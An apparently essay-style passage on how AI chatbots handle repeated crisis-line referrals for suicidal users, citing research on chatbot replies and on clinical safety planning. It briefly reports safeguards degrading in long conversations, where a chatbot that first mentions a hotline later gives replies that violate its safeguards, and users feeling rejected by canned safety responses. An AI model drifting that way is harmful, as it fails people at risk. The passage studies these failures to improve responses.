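There is little direct evidence on repeated referrals. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used AI chatbots for their mental health, and some had felt rejected by the chatbots' safety responses when they were most in need. The sample was small and the chatbots are now old. McBain and colleagues (2025) put 30 questions related to suicide to three chatbots, 100 times each, and compared the replies with clinicians' ratings of how risky each question was. The chatbots didn't directly answer the questions that clinicians rated as most dangerous, but they didn't reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. Each question was asked on its own, so the study can't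 show what a chatbot does after someone reports that the hotline didn't help. The paired test proposed earlier could be adapted to examine this by comparing replies to a person who hasn't sought help with replies to one who has.

Unlike restarting a router, calling a crisis line may help tonight even if it didn't last week, because the person's state has changed or somebody else answers. If someone is in immediate danger, emergency help is still the right answer, however often they have heard it. So the assistant should keep the crisis line available, but its reply should include more than the number.

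Dropping the referral altogether would be a worse mistake than repeating it. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly mention a hotline when someone first expressed suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violated those safeguards. Training an assistant only to avoid repeating itself could make this failure more likely.

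As with the factory reset, it is useful to ask what happened when the person tried. They may have hung up after a long wait, felt judged, worried that the line would send the police, or been unable to speak freely at home. Somebody who can't talk aloud could use a text or chat service. Somebody whose therapy isn't working could tell the therapist so, or ask for a different therapist or kind of treatment, and the assistant could help them work out what to say.

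Clinicians do much more than give out a crisis line number. They recommend asking directly about suicidal thoughts, and many use safety planning, a method developed by the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown. The clinician and the patient write down the patient's warning signs, ways to cope alone, people and places that provide distraction, people to ask for help, and professional services. They also agree on how to make the patient's surroundings safer. The crisis line is only one entry in the plan, so the patient has other options if the call goes badly.

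Stanley and colleagues (2018) compared emergency departments that offered safety planning and follow-up phone calls with departments that gave usual care. Among 1,640 patients, about 3% of those offered planning and calls showed suicidal behaviour over the next six months, compared with 5% of those given usual care. The hospitals weren't randomly assigned, and trained staff did the planning and made the calls, so the result doesn't show that an AI assistant could achieve the same. It does suggest that people at risk benefit from more than a referral.

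Developers' rules only partly cover this situation. Under Anthropic's constitution, users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. The exception for risk is sensible, but it means a person at risk who has already tried the usual services will keep getting referrals, so the quality of those referrals matters a great deal. OpenAI's 2025 text instructed models to support users' ties with other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. An assistant that keeps talking with someone because every referral has failed should also help them reach a friend or relative, perhaps by drafting the first message.

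An assistant should also be honest about its limits. Without the right tools, it can't send help, alert a relative or check on the person the next day, and someone in distress may assume that it can. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was exploring ways to connect ChatGPT users with licensed therapists. Such a service would let the assistant hand the person over to a therapist instead of only suggesting one, and the therapist would need to know, with consent, what the person had already tried.
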